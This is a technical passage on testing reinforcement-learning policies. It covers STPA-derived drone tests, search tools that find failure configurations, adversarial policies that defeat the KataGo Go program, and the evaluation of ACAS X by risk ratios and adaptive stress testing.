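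Testing a phase on its own makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but it fixes the starting state. In a whole mission, the drone might reach the tree tilted or off course after flying through wind. Lan and colleagues' relay experiment showed how badly a policy can do from states its ordinary tests leave out, so the whole mission needs tests as well.

The policy succeeded in all 20 flights in still air and all 20 in a wind of 2.25 metres per second. It succeeded in 19 flights at 4.5 metres per second, 11 at 9 metres per second and 8 at 18 metres per second. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 18 flights.

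The drop to 11 successes in 20 flights is far too large to be chance, but 20 flights are too few to show that the cluster is harder than the single tree. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The 2025 slides label the condition with 11 successes "heavy wind", while the 2026 paper calls it medium. The label matters when someone specifies an operating range. A wind of 9 metres per second is a fresh breeze, which a delivery drone will meet on many ordinary days, so this was not an extreme test.

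The two accounts also differ on what happened in still air. According to the slides, the drone kept its minimum distance from the tree, but according to the paper, it came too close without crashing. If the paper is right, the hazard that the analysis was meant to prevent occurred in the easiest condition, and the 100% success rate did not reflect it. A test plan based on STPA should count hazards as well as crashes, because a drone that passes 10 centimetres from a tree may have avoided a crash only by luck.

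From these results, Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles that do not vary in size. One of the 20 flights at that wind speed failed, which is a high rate for anything that could injure a person. The safe limit could be anywhere between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, or below 4.5 if the requirement is strict. Forests contain trees of different sizes, often in clusters, so the restriction on obstacles excludes much of the drone's intended mission.

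### What an auditor can check

With a complete STPA record, an auditor can trace each test back to a loss, ask for more tests where people could die, and dispute any step in the reasoning from the loss to the test. The statement "We tested strong winds" includes none of that reasoning for the auditor to examine.

The drone study provides only part of this record. In the spacecraft example, the analysis comes first and produces the test. Senczyszyn and colleagues applied disturbances first, then identified the loss scenarios from the failed flights. Their method lists many other disturbances, including sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed readings, slow motors and fog, but the published results cover only wind and obstacles. An auditor can see why a failure in wind matters, but not why wind should be tested before delayed readings.

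The analysis also depends on who does it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an STPA of an RL system that controls insulin injections. Three analysts met every two weeks for about six months, and one of them had worked extensively with physicians. A team without that experience could easily have missed hazards that doctors know from practice. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) notes that new practitioners may get stuck when writing scenarios, and proposes a formal structure that helps reviewers find gaps.

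In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed attempts to apply STPA to machine learning and concluded that analysts should also look for hazards in the development process. The drone's trouble with wind is a good example, since Senczyszyn and colleagues traced it to a lack of such disturbances in training. An analyst who had examined the training plan could have predicted the problem before the first test flight.

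Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario and may miss rare cases. Search algorithms can find failures that no analyst listed, but someone still has to define what the algorithms may vary.

### One factor at a time

The published drone tests combine wind with a single tree, or three trees with still air. They do not include three trees in wind. If wind and tree clusters caused failures independently, the success rates would multiply:

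0.90 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50

The real figure could be much lower, because the two conditions may make each other worse. A drone that drifts half a metre may miss a single tree but could crash when flying between three. Testing each condition separately cannot reveal this, however many flights the tests include.

Raz and colleagues handled starting conditions better, by varying them together in the second series, but they describe the other disturbances as separate tests. The passing limits in their results table therefore do not together define a tested region. A descent that starts at 31 km with an angle error of 2° and a false altitude reading could be within the limits on every row and still be a combination that nobody tried.

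Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did combine disturbances in a related study of drone landing, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, and failure rates rose by up to 60%.

Combined tests need not take many flights. Suppose the drone team varied wind, tree layout, sensor noise, sensor delay, motor lag and fog, each at three settings. There are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but a standard experimental design called an orthogonal array includes every pair of settings in only 18 of them. At 20 simulated flights each, that makes 360 flights. This design would include strong wind with a cluster of trees, but it could miss a failure that requires three particular settings at once. One-factor tests are still useful afterwards for finding which disturbance caused a failure.

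### After retraining on a failed test

In response to the failures, Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the policy for a further 3 million time steps at each wind level and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. According to the 2025 slides, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

Developers should fix a weakness they find, but the fix changes what the test measures. The 55% result showed how the policy coped with a condition its training had neglected. After the fix, the 95% result shows how well the policy learned that condition, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would cope with another condition that training neglected.

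Suppose analysts choose ten disturbances and the policy fails four of them. The developers train on those four, and the new policy passes all ten. If training on a disturbance helps only with that disturbance, and the ten were typical of what the drone will encounter, the policy will still fail about 40% of the disturbances outside the list. The first round of tests supports that estimate, and the perfect score in the second round is no reason to lower it. Training on wind may make the drone steadier in general, but only a test with an unfamiliar disturbance can show that.

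The strength of the evidence from a retest depends on what the developers reuse in training. If they train on the exact flights that failed, the policy may learn only those flights, and repeating them proves almost nothing. If they train on the same wind speed but test with newly generated flights, the result is a fair estimate for that wind speed. Given enough flights, the drone's 95% could support a claim about winds of 9 metres per second, but not a claim that the policy is robust in general.

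The old tests also need repeating after any retraining, because a drone that has learned to lean into the wind might overcorrect in still air. The slides give a new result only for wind, so they do not show whether the policy still completes every flight without wind or does any better among three trees.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by training on every disturbance from the start. Raz and colleagues point out that training becomes less effective as developers vary more factors, and that the resulting policy's limits still need testing.

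It would be better for a separate team to keep some disturbances, such as gusts that change direction, from the developers, as the verification team did with its test plan for the delivery vehicle. If the policy fails and the developers then train on those gusts, the team has to replace that test with another kind of disturbance. Each repair uses up a test, and analysts will eventually run out of new ones to suggest.

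## Driving, walking and Go-playing agents: failures found by search algorithms

A search algorithm can keep generating tests after analysts have run out of ideas. It takes a test, changes the conditions slightly, and keeps the changes that seem to bring the policy closer to failure. Most of the tools below vary only the *configuration*, the conditions at the start of an episode.

### From training failures to new tests

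Simulating one episode can take tens of seconds, so a search that simulates every candidate is slow. Uesato and colleagues had proposed a faster method that uses a policy's frequent failures during training as clues to where the finished policy may still fail. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built this idea into a tool called INDAGO.

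One of their policies parks a simulated car. It has to reach a given spot, facing the right way, without hitting the cars already there. The configuration consists of the target spot, the occupied spots, and the car's starting position and heading. INDAGO then works in four steps:

1. It takes the training log, which records the configuration of each episode and whether the policy failed. It drops the earliest episodes, in which the policy acted almost at random and failed everywhere. Without the first 30% of the log, 206 parking failures remained.
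2. It trains a small neural network on the log to predict failure from the configuration alone.
3. It takes a configuration, often one that failed in training, and changes it repeatedly to raise the predicted chance of failure. The network's gradients show which value to change. Turning the car to face away from its spot, for example, might make the task harder.
4. It runs the configuration with the highest prediction in the simulator. Only this step shows whether the policy really fails.

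For the third step, INDAGO can use *hill climbing*, which improves one configuration at a time, or a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of configurations and also combines parts of two to make a new one.

Biagiola and Tonella tested two more policies, one that keeps a humanoid robot walking for 300 time steps and one that drives a car along a track using camera images. They trained all three policies until each had succeeded in 100 episodes in a row. Each search method then proposed 100 configurations, and they repeated the experiment ten times. In the walking and driving simulators, which contain randomness, they ran each configuration ten times and counted a failure only if the policy failed in more than half of the runs.

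One baseline picked configurations at random. The other was Uesato and colleagues' method, which generates many random configurations and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uesato and colleagues' method | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

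The numbers are average failures per 100 configurations, with INDAGO in its best settings, and are not failure rates in use. The driving policy failed on 42 of every 100 tracks that the genetic algorithm proposed and on 1 of every 100 random tracks. Only the random-track figure resembles an estimate of how often the policy fails within the declared range.

To check that the failures came from weaknesses in the policies and not from impossible tasks, the team resumed training on the failed configurations. The policies learned to complete all of them.

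Biagiola and Tonella also tried a much simpler method, rerunning configurations that had failed in training. The parking policy failed on 31 of them, more failures than either version of INDAGO found. The method did about as well as hill climbing in driving and worse than both versions of INDAGO for the humanoid. It takes almost no effort, so testers should do it first.

INDAGO searches for the cases most likely to end in failure, regardless of how much harm the failure would cause. It counts a parking attempt that runs out of time the same as a crash. It also searches only a narrow range for the humanoid, whose joint positions and speeds can start at most 0.03 units from their normal values. The search therefore could not reach most of the handover postures from which Lan and colleagues' walking policies often fell.

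### Many failures or many kinds of failure

A hundred failures with one cause tell a developer little more than one failure does. Biagiola and Tonella therefore grouped the failures into clusters of similar configurations, and separately into clusters of similar behaviour, such as the path the car took. They calculated two numbers for each method. *Coverage* is the share of clusters in which the method found at least one failure. *Entropy* measures how evenly its failures are spread:

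H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

where k is the number of clusters and pᵢ the share of the method's failures in cluster i. Suppose that there are four clusters and 20 failures. Five failures in each cluster give an entropy of 1. If 17 are in one cluster and one in each of the others, the entropy drops to 0.42, although coverage is 100% in both cases.

The genetic algorithm found 42 driving failures on varied tracks, with an entropy of 0.98 across the track clusters. Entropy across the behaviour clusters was only 0.13, so the car was leaving the road in much the same way nearly every time. Hill climbing found 11 failures, with a behavioural entropy of 0.87. Those 11 are probably more useful to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with the policy.

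*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) makes variety a goal of the search itself. Its tool, INDAGO-Nexus, scores each candidate test on its predicted chance of failure and on its distance from the tests already selected. A genetic algorithm evolves 50 candidates over up to 50 generations and favours those that no other candidate beats on both scores. When progress stalls, the tool saves one candidate, usually the best compromise between the two scores, and restarts the search.

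The team compared INDAGO-Nexus with INDAGO over 50 runs on the same three tasks, counting each cluster of behaviour as one unique failure. INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 unique failures in parking, against 5 for INDAGO, and 5.5 in driving, against 3, which the paper reports as gains of 40% and 83%. Both tools found one in the humanoid task. In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures in total, 10 against 14.5, which is a reasonable trade-off for finding two more kinds.

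The 83% comes from a difference of two and a half clusters, and the results varied a lot between runs. Bartlett and colleagues compared their tool with INDAGO's genetic algorithm because it had found the most failures, but Biagiola and Tonella had already shown that hill climbing finds more varied ones. The tool's advantage over hill climbing might well be smaller.

INDAGO-Nexus also reportedly found its first failure up to 67% sooner than INDAGO. But INDAGO's times hardly varied from run to run, which suggests that they mostly reflect a fixed time allowance.

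### Old failures counted as new

INDAGO's network learns only from the configuration and the final result of each episode. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use what happened in between as well. Their tool, DreamTest, trains a *world model*, a neural network that learns from the step-by-step log how the policy acts and how its surroundings respond. Given a new configuration, the model predicts the policy's first action and its result, uses those to predict the next step, and continues until the predicted episode ends. The danger score for one such episode is

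s = Σₜ P(the episode ends at step t) × P(it ends in failure, if it ends at t)

and DreamTest averages it over many predicted episodes. The score ranks configurations but is not a failure probability, because the team deliberately trained the model on more failures than the log contained in proportion.

Predicting the whole episode helped most where the outcome depended on a long interaction. The team measured how well the tool ranked failures above successes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the predicted episodes, the driving score fell from 0.39 to 0.18. The score for the humanoid hardly changed, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot falls.

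Xu and colleagues also found two flaws in how earlier studies had evaluated such tools.

Training logs go out of date because the policy keeps learning after each episode is recorded. Rerunning logged configurations with the finished policies changed the result in 2% of parking episodes, 8% of humanoid episodes and 10% of driving episodes, though some of these changes may be due to chance in the simulator. Parking failures were rare to begin with, so even a 2% change meant that more than half of the recorded failures had become successes. A predictor that scores well on the old labels may therefore be good at finding weaknesses the policy no longer has.

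The second flaw is that searches starting from known failures can return the same failures and count them as discoveries. In driving, the genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest proposed 50 tracks, of which an average of 36.8 made the policy fail. Of these, 33.0 were exact copies of tracks in the log, so only 3.8 were new. Xu and colleagues suspect that the more accurate model made this worse by keeping the search close to a track it correctly rated as dangerous.

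This casts doubt on INDAGO's 42 driving failures. Xu and colleagues found an average of 0.4 new failures in 50 tracks when they used a single network of INDAGO's type with a genetic algorithm. Their training logs differed from the original study's, so we can't infer from their result how many of the 42 were copies, but the share could be large.

The comparison counted only new failures. Each method had 50 simulator runs, and the experiment was repeated ten times. The best version of DreamTest combined ten world models and found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 in the humanoid task and 12.2 in driving. The best competing combinations found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, respectively, though the humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving, and at most four in the humanoid task.

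The definition of a "new" failure is still loose, because two configurations count as different if any value differs in the fourth decimal place. A track with a slightly altered bend is therefore a new failure even if the car leaves the road at the same point. To address this, Xu and colleagues also clustered the failures by behaviour. They repeated the count for every number of clusters from 2 to 40, since a single choice could favour one method. DreamTest covered the most clusters in most of these comparisons, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clusters are only a proxy for distinct faults.

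### Spreading tests when failures are sparse

The tools described so far need a training log that contains failures, which a buyer or an authority may not have. Other tools search for episodes with low reward, which works only if the reward falls as the policy approaches failure. In cart pole, a standard exercise in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode earns the same total reward, however close the pole came to falling.

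An unsafe policy can even earn more reward than a safe one. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, separates functional faults, where the policy reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, where it scores too little. A car that ignores a stop sign arrives sooner and may score higher, so a search for low scores would miss the fault.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) presents Priority Random Testing, which uses neither rewards nor logs. The method starts where a person expects the task to be hardest and spreads tests evenly over the range by filling the largest gaps first. If a drone has flown in winds of 0, 2, 5 and 12 metres per second and the range ends at 20, a test at 20 would be 8 away from the nearest earlier test, while one midway between 5 and 12 would be only 3.5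 away. The method therefore tests close to 20 next, and then close to 16.

When there are several variables, the search algorithm finds the variable with the largest gap between tested values and chooses a value in that gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests near that value and repeats the process for the next variable. The algorithm tests the edges of each range first, which is useful where the extremes are hardest. If the middle is harder, the tester can remap the range so that the algorithm tests the middle first.

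Lin and colleagues chose policies that rarely fail. They measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs. They used cart pole, a humanoid, a lander that must touch down on a pad, and an underpowered car that must build up speed to climb a hill.

| | Cart pole | Lander | Hill car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
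| Tests needed: random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Tests needed: Priority Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Tests needed: MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Tests needed: G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

MDPFuzz is a *fuzzer*, a program that makes new tests by altering earlier ones, and it uses the reward as a guide. On cart pole, where the reward gives no guidance, it needed almost five times as many tests as random selection. G-Model trains a generative network to produce tests.

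The hill car is the only task on which Priority Random Testing did worse than MDPFuzz. Lin and colleagues had guessed that the car would struggle most when it started at rest near the bottom of the valley, but the failures came from starting points some way to one side. The reward, however, fell steadily as the starting point got closer to those failures. MDPFuzz took an average of 96 tests to find a failure, but that figure excludes the 2,000 successful tests that the team gave it to start with. A tester who also had to run those would have found a failure sooner with Priority Random Testing.

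The method's advantage depends on a person's guess about difficulty. The guess is easy in simple tasks with two or four variables. In the humanoid task, which has 47 variables, the method needed fewer tests on average than every baseline, but its lead over two of them could be due to chance. Trying every combination of just two values per variable would take 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, tests, so tests spread evenly over that many variables cover the possibilities very sparsely.

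### Whether coverage predicts failures

MDPFuzz relies on the plausible assumption that a test is more likely to expose a fault if it takes the policy into unfamiliar states. It builds a statistical model of the state sequences it has already seen and favors tests whose sequences are unlikely under that model. Its developers compared versions with and without this guidance in twelve-hour campaigns on four tasks and concluded that the guidance helped.

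Mazouni (2025), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt the tool and repeated the comparison on those four tasks and three new ones, adding random testing as a further baseline. In most cases, the version without the coverage model found more faults. Changing the coverage model's settings did not help, and Mazouni concluded that the model does not lead to finding more faults. In Xu and colleagues' parking experiment, the version without the coverage model also found slightly more new failures, averaging 0.7 in 50 tests compared with 0.5 for the version with it.

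The guidance can also be slow. Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds to analyse a single humanoid test. Preparing the 2,000 starting tests would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched that part off.

Spreading tests evenly has worked better than seeking novel state sequences, but an even spread is only loosely related to finding failures. Lin and colleagues measured how widely each method's tests were spread over the starting range. Priority Random Testing had the widest spread on every task, and it was usually quick to find a failure. On the hill car, however, MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests to find a failure, although its tests were much more concentrated than random ones. A search that happens to concentrate on the right region will be fast, but it can miss failures in other regions. On cart pole, one method found many failures but none in a region near the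 left edge, and Lin and colleagues expected that more tests would hardly have helped.

Neither coverage nor diversity predicts how many failures remain undiscovered. A high coverage score means that a method found at least one failure in most of the clusters, but the clusters include only failures that at least one method found. If every method misses a kind of failure, it has no cluster and cannot lower any method's coverage score.

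If random testing produces n failures and f₁ of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen kind is roughly f₁/n. With 40 failures, six of them one-offs, that chance is about 15%. The estimate does not hold for a directed search, which chooses each test based on earlier results and may keep returning to the same kind of failure. It also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds, and it doesn't measure how harmful an unseen kind might be.

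### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds a configuration that makes the policy fail in the simulator, anyone can confirm the failure by rerunning that configuration. This check doesn't depend on how the search found the failure or how good the predictor was.

A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. On the hill car, G-Model found none in 19 of 20 runs of 100,000 tests each, while random testing found 56 in the same number of tests. An applicant who submitted one of those 19 runs could truthfully report that an advanced search found no failures in 100,000 tests, but the authority would learn almost nothing from it.

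What matters is the *power* of the search, the probability that it finds a failure of a given kind if the policy has one. Suppose that an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a policy has a flaw like the hill car's. If the search finds such a flaw in only one run out of 20, an empty result lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%.

If the search finds such a flaw in 19 runs out of 20, the same empty result lowers it to about 5%.

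An advantage of random testing is that its chance of missing every failure is easy to calculate. At a rate of 56 failures in 100,000 tests, 1,000 random tests have a 57% chance of finding none, and 10,000 have a less than 1% chance. There is no such formula for a directed search, and the quality of its predictor is only a rough guide to how likely it is to miss failures. On configurations they had not seen, INDAGO's networks flagged 17% of the failures in parking, 48% in the humanoid and 12% in driving. A search with a weak predictor can still find some failures, but if it finds none, that is poor evidence that none exist.

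The power of a directed search has to be measured by experiment. The tester could take versions of the policy with known flaws, for example from earlier in training, and count how often the search finds those flaws within the planned budget. Lin and colleagues' comparison works much like this, because random testing had already established that all four policies fail. Their results also show that power measured on one system does not carry over to another. MDPFuzz beat random testing by a factor of more than 20 on the hill car, not counting its preparation, but did far worse than random testing on cart pole.

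An experiment with planted flaws probably overstates a search algorithm's power to find failures, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. It is also least informative about the rarest failures, since nobody has a collection of one-in-a-billion failures to test the algorithm on. No testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation, so Zolfagharian pairs his search tool with a monitor that tracks the policy in use.

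An applicant whose search found no failures should report what the search could vary, how many simulator runs it used, whether it started from known failures, and how often it found known flaws of a similar size. Without that last figure, readers can conclude only that this particular search found nothing in that many simulator runs.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

The searches above choose only how an episode starts. A stronger search can act at every step and respond to what the policy does. The best-known example comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it completely.

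KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, and it is much stronger than the best human professionals. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze KataGo so it could no longer learn, then used RL to train an opponent solely to beat it. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

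Amateurs easily beat the opponent. In its typical win against KataGo, it lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. Giving KataGo more computation per move helped, but it lost about 72% of games even with 10 million search steps per move.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The trained opponent also won some games, though far fewer, against other superhuman programs it had not trained against, so the weakness does not seem to be limited to one training run.

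KataGo's ordinary games had given no sign of this weakness. It had played millions of games against itself and had excellent results against strong players, but neither side in those games was trying to surround a ring, so the dangerous positions hardly ever arose. Its strength in normal play did not limit how badly it could do in positions that normal play avoids, and ten times as many games of the same sort might not have revealed the problem.

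The weakness proved difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions from the attack. The second was several rounds of training a new attacker and then training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

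Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents, which won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of these opponents used variations of the same ring.

As with the delivery drone, repeating the old test after a repair proves little, so a retest needs a new search against the repaired policy, with at least as much effort as the first. Go should be an easy case for a defender, because the rules are fixed, the simulator is perfect, and the program starts out far better than its opponents.

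### Weather does not look for weaknesses

An engineer could reply that the Go result has little to do with aircraft or delivery drones. KataGo lost to an opponent trained solely to beat it, whereas no opponent controls wind and traffic to cause a crash. A dangerous sequence that an opponent could produce on purpose matters little if it is too unlikely to occur by chance in the fleet's lifetime.

When the disturbances are natural, the existence of a failure is not enough to reject a system, since almost any policy will fail if something can push it hard enough at every step. The tester also has to consider how likely the sequence of disturbances is. The developers of the collision avoidance system ACAS X weighted their search by this likelihood.

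But the reply assumes that someone knows how rare the dangerous states are in use, and random tests cannot establish how often very rare states occur. In a fleet that makes 100,000 flights a day, a sequence with a probability of one in 10 million per flight would occur about once every 100 days. Drones in a fleet also run the same policy, so if a particular pattern of gusts defeats it, every drone in the same valley may meet that pattern on the same afternoon.

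The reply is more clearly wrong where people are part of the system's surroundings. Some people may want the system to fail, and once one of them has found a method, others can copy it, as Pelrine did. Others mean no harm but adapt to the system's behavior. For example, drivers who notice that a self-driving car always brakes when they cut in may cut in more often, so a situation that was rare when the engineers recorded the traffic becomes common because of the policy itself.

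Training is also a search, and it can find errors in the simulator. If a simulator makes steep descents slightly safer than they really are, a policy rewarded for speed will learn to descend steeply. In use, it will keep returning to the states where the simulator was wrong, even though no one intended this and wind doesn't cause it.

A tester can use the Go researchers' method without assuming a malicious opponent. For the conflict-resolution tool, the tester could train a second policy to fly the intruding aircraft and reward it for causing a loss of separation, while limiting it to turns, climbs and delays that real aircraft and pilots produce. Real traffic could therefore cause any failure the policy finds, even if no pilot would try to.

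## ACAS X: weighing how bad a scenario is against how likely it is

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used a second learner in this way to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them how to climb or descend to avoid it. They penalised the learner for each improbable manoeuvre instead of setting hard limits on what the aircraft could do, so it searched for the most likely near collision.

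ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the warning system that all large airliners carry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it with several research laboratories, including Johns Hopkins APL. The American standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018.

### A policy computed from a model

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, and if they would pass too close, it picks a climb or a descent, assuming the pilot will respond after five seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a case in which a pilot did something else. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 while one pilot was following TCAS and the other was following a controller's contrary instruction. Reversing the first pilot's advice would have prevented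 the collision, but the TCAS rules did not allow for that.

ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of numbers. To compute the table, its developers described an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, costs, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The costs work like Cone and colleagues' penalties, with a near collision costing far more than advice. An algorithm called dynamic programming starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time:

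J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, c is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that s′ comes next. Suppose that a near collision costs 1 and advice to climb costs 0.01. If the risk of a near collision is 4% without advice and 0.5% with it, the expected cost is 0.04 without advice and 0.015 with it, so the table entry is "climb". If the risk without advice is only 0.8%, the expected cost without advice is 0.008, which is less than the 0.01 cost of the advice alone, so the entry is "no advice".

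The real problem has up to 10 million states, and an ordinary computer solves it in about ten minutes.

ACAS X did not learn by trial and error. The algorithm received all the probabilities in advance and computed the best action for every state without running an episode. It is still probably the closest relative of an RL policy that has become an aviation standard, because RL solves the same kind of problem when the probabilities are unknown or too complicated to write down. In both cases, people choose the costs, an optimiser produces the policy, and testers then have to find out how it behaves. (Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate the table of a sister system, ACAS Xu.)

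An optimised policy can only be as good as its model. The ACAS X developers' model left out approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. In simulations of those approaches, an early version of ACAS X gave 10,363 advisories and TCAS gave 7,580, although ACAS X gave far fewer than TCAS overall.

### An expected range built from radar tracks

Flight records alone don't contain enough dangerous encounters for a test. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one in 100 million flight hours. Near collisions are more common but still rare, so testers have to generalise from recorded traffic to create millions of artificial encounters, as Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*.

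Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) presented the model for aircraft in contact with air traffic control in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*. They collected nine months of tracks from more than 120 radars. A first filter found about 5.2 million possible encounters, and 411,867 remained after they removed poor data, formation flights, parallel approaches and other unsuitable cases.

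They then fitted two *Bayesian networks*, which record how the probability of each variable depends on others. One generates the conditions of an encounter, such as the altitude band, the aircraft's speeds and how close the aircraft would pass if nobody intervened. The other updates each aircraft's vertical rate and turn rate every second. A simulated encounter normally runs from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after.

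The networks represent the joint distribution of the parameters, which a table of separate ranges leaves out. If the model drew climb rate and turn rate independently, it would produce too many aircraft that climb steeply and turn sharply at the same time.

The team checked the model against the radar data on features it had not been fitted to. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft close on each other very slowly are hard for TCAS. These made up 0.34% of the recorded set and 0.56% of the simulated one. The team considered the model realistic enough. The second difference is small in absolute terms, but the model produced these slow encounters about 65% more often than they occurred in the radar data.

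Besides using this model, ACAS X's developers replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had given an alert, simulated particular procedures with pilot errors added, and reused stress tests whose parameters went beyond anything in the radar data.

### The risk ratio

A collision avoidance system can prevent near collisions, but it can also cause them by sending an aircraft into another's path. Testers therefore simulate the same encounters with and without the system, including the harmless ones, and calculate the *risk ratio*:

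risk ratio = P(near collision | encounter, with system) / P(near collision | encounter, without system)

A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and 0.05 means that 5 near collisions remain for every 100 there would have been without the system. The ratio does not distinguish near collisions the system failed to prevent from those it caused.

In the 2012 tests, Kochenderfer and colleagues obtained a risk ratio of 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, a reduction of 46%. They describe this as a 54% improvement in safety, but 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remained.

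A report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives TCAS a much better ratio of 0.0159, from 500,000 sampled encounters in which both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots followed its advice. The assumption about pilots makes an enormous difference. If neither pilot responded in 5% of encounters, and those encounters were otherwise typical, the ratio would be

0.95 × 0.0159 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.065,

which is four times as high. The number of aircraft matters too. With a third aircraft nearby, another MIT Lincoln Laboratory report found, TCAS left more than twice as many near collisions unresolved and caused about five times as many as in one-on-one encounters.

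Later tests of ACAS X used far larger sets. Lee and colleagues reproduce these results, which come from many studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-based model described above | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

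The sets have to be large because near collisions are rare. In 10,000 encounters from the radar-based model, a tester should expect about two near collisions with either system, which is far too few to tell the systems apart. Six million encounters give more than 1,000 for each system, if every encounter has equal weight.

The safety benefit of ACAS X ranges from 17% to 54% depending on the encounters tested, so the 54% figure would overstate the benefit in actual traffic if that traffic looks more like the other test sets. ACAS X also roughly halved the number of alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes reducing alerts as a design goal alongside safety.

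The developers adjusted the 2012 version over six rounds and ran each revision through all the test sets. As with Cone and colleagues' network, results on encounters used for tuning may overstate how well the system performs. An encounter model reduces this problem because it can generate new encounters for a final test, but it does not remove the problem because the new encounters contain the same modelling errors as the old ones.

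### A search that penalises improbable moves

A risk ratio gives testers an average but does not explain the near collisions that remain. To find and study them, Lee and colleagues used *adaptive stress testing*. The system under test runs in a simulator, and a second learner chooses the disturbances at each step. Its reward has three parts:

- R_E, a fixed reward, if the episode ends in a near collision;
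- −d, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft, if it ends without one;
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability (for continuous quantities, the probability density) of disturbance x in state s.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path to a near collision is the one with the highest total reward.

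An invented example shows the effect. An intruder makes three moves. On each move, it flies steadily with probability 0.90, turns slightly with probability 0.09, or swerves hard with probability 0.01. R_E is 100, and distance is in feet.

| Moves | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard swerves | 0.000001 | −13.8 | Near collision | 86.2 |
| Two slight turns, then steady | 0.0073 | −4.9 | Near collision | 95.1 |
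| Steady throughout | 0.73 | −0.3 | Passes at 900 feet | −900.3 |

The learner chooses the two slight turns, which are about 7,300 times as probable as the three swerves. The distance penalty helps it find them by scoring a pass at 600 feet better than one at 900, which guides the search toward closer passes.

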